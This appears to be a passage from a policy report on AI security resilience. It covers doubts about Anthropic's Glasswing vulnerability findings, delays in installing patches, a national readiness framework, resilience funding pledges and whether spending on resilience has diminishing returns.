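Several security specialists doubt that the findings are as valuable as Anthropic suggests. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but the ratings come from Anthropic's public ledger.

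The ledger also shows fewer fixed flaws than the dashboard. In September, the ledger listed 202 and the dashboard 421. By November, the totals were 217 and 629, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic did not answer the magazine's questions before publication. The security expert Bruce Schneier had complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that the company was withholding the details outsiders would need to check its claims.

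Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November he had examined 34 and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. His experience shows that false reports take up time needed to fix real flaws. It does not disprove the 94.2% figure, because it covers only one project, and careful maintainers may have left fewer flaws to find.

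Garrity still considers AI valuable for finding flaws. He also notes that attackers are exploiting almost none of the flaws Glasswing found. Defenders may have fixed the dangerous ones in time, which would make the project a success, or attackers may never have wanted them, which would make much of the effort wasted. Counts of flaws and fixes are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### From a published fix to an installed one

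A maintainer's fix protects users only after they install it. Jennifer Roberts, an official at the US health research agency ARPA-H, said that health-care organizations take 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability, while other sectors take 60 to 90, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. If AI cut the time for writing a fix from two weeks to 45 minutes, a hospital's average delay would fall by at most 3%.

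Publishing a fix can increase the danger for organizations that are slow to install it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google and its security company Mandiant have found at least one criminal or state operation that turns newly released fixes into working attacks without human involvement.

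The number of fixes has also risen sharply. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft had released more than 5,100 security fixes by mid-November, after averaging about 100 a month in 2025. According to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026), the US standards institute NIST can no longer add details to every entry in the public catalogue of known flaws. It now prioritizes flaws that attackers already exploit and flaws in important software.

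Organizations cannot simply install every fix immediately, because a faulty one can stop a system from working. One of Microsoft's April updates could make some servers restart repeatedly. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets customers choose whether to install AI-written fixes before its engineers have finished testing them or wait until they have.

An organization can get much of the known benefit for a small share of this work by first repairing the flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026, only about 200 had appeared on the US government's list of such flaws. When the government added a flaw in the remote-login program OpenSSH to the list in November, federal agencies had three days to fix it. However, the government lists a flaw only after somebody has exploited it, and attackers with better tools may be able to exploit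 many more.

### Measuring a country's readiness

Governments could spend resilience money better if they knew where their countries were weakest. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring this with three groups of indicators. Vulnerability covers conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers the means to respond straight after an attack, including medical stockpiles and how quickly organizations install fixes. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as DNA screening rules and training for security specialists.

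Developers could also use the results. If a country had weak computer defences, a developer might compensate by setting its model to refuse more hacking requests from users there. However, an attacker abroad could still target that country with a less restricted model.

Gandhi and colleagues report only one application, their own trial on Australia, which used public data and covered cyberattacks and biological and chemical attacks. They identified possible improvements, including larger medical stockpiles and better security practice across government. They did not give Australia a score, because they had no standard for adequate resilience and no comparable results for other countries. Some of the data were out of date, and no computer-security index they found had detailed enough figures.

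Even a complete assessment would measure only capacity, and nobody yet knows how closely capacity predicts harm. A large stockpile of vaccines raises a country's score even if they are the wrong ones. Researchers cannot tell which of the framework's indicators matter most until they have evidence of how AI causes harm in practice. Gandhi and colleagues list this evidence among the main needs for future work.

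### Pledges and spending

Published figures for resilience funding mix money promised with money spent. The table combines the figures that Bengio and colleagues compiled up to February 2026 with the prizes that DARPA announced in 2025.

| Funder | Amount | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Several causes, including technical solutions for AI resilience | Pledge |
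| OpenAI | $50 million | AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity | Commitment |
| Anthropic | $10 million | Research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects | Announcement |
| UK AI Security Institute | Up to £4 million | Projects to protect societal systems | Grants awarded |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $2 million | Research and education, including labels for AI-made media | Fund |
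| DARPA and ARPA-H | $9.9 million | Prizes for the top three teams and for putting their systems to use | Prizes |

The $25 billion pledge is far larger than all the other amounts together, but it also covers other causes, and the published total doesn't show how much will go to resilience or when. If resilience received just 1% of it, that $250 million would still exceed everything else in the table. Much of the smaller funding from OpenAI and Anthropic is for education or economic research, which would do little against a cyberattack or an engineered virus. TechRepublic reported that OpenAI has since committed $1 billion to giving defenders access to its Daybreak models, but this figure is also a commitment rather than a record of spending.

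Bengio and colleagues conclude that known investment in resilience remains small compared with investment in AI. Private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024 alone. The comparison covers only resilience spending labelled as AI-related. It leaves out what hospitals, banks and governments already spend on security and public health, which also helps against attackers who use AI, so the total spent on protecting society is much larger.

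### Whether returns to resilience diminish

The available evidence suggests that returns to resilience, like returns to robustness, can fall. In the invented DNA example, improving the software helped little once most of the remaining danger came from suppliers that did not use it. If returns stayed steady for resilience but fell for robustness, the case for moving money to resilience would strengthen as spending on robustness grew.

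The evidence from Glasswing is weaker. Between September and November 2026, the ledger grew by 4,613 entries, while the number marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,654. The OpenSSH team has also noticed that different researchers using similar AI tools find the same flaws. Each further search may therefore find fewer new ones. But maintainers had fixed 12% of reported flaws by November, up from 6% in May. Neither trend is firm, because fixes lag behind reports and Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches.

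Returns also depend on whether the money goes to the bottleneck. If maintainers cannot fix the flaws they already know about, spending another million dollars on finding flaws achieves little, while spending it on paying maintainers could achieve a great deal. Bengio and colleagues cite Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in 2012, as an example. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because damaged roads and railways kept airline staff from getting to work.

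Some spending on resilience could increase harm. A tool that helps defenders find flaws can also help attackers. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite suggests attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. A government that pays for such a tool has to consider who else will be able to use it.

None of these studies compares model safeguards with resilience measures by how much harm each prevents per dollar. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* mentions several reports that describe DNA screening as cost-effective, but a cost-effective measure can still prevent less harm per dollar than another. Testers also record results in units that cannot be converted into one another, such as the hours an expert needs to jailbreak a model, the share of redesigned proteins that screening flags, and the number of software flaws that maintainers fix.
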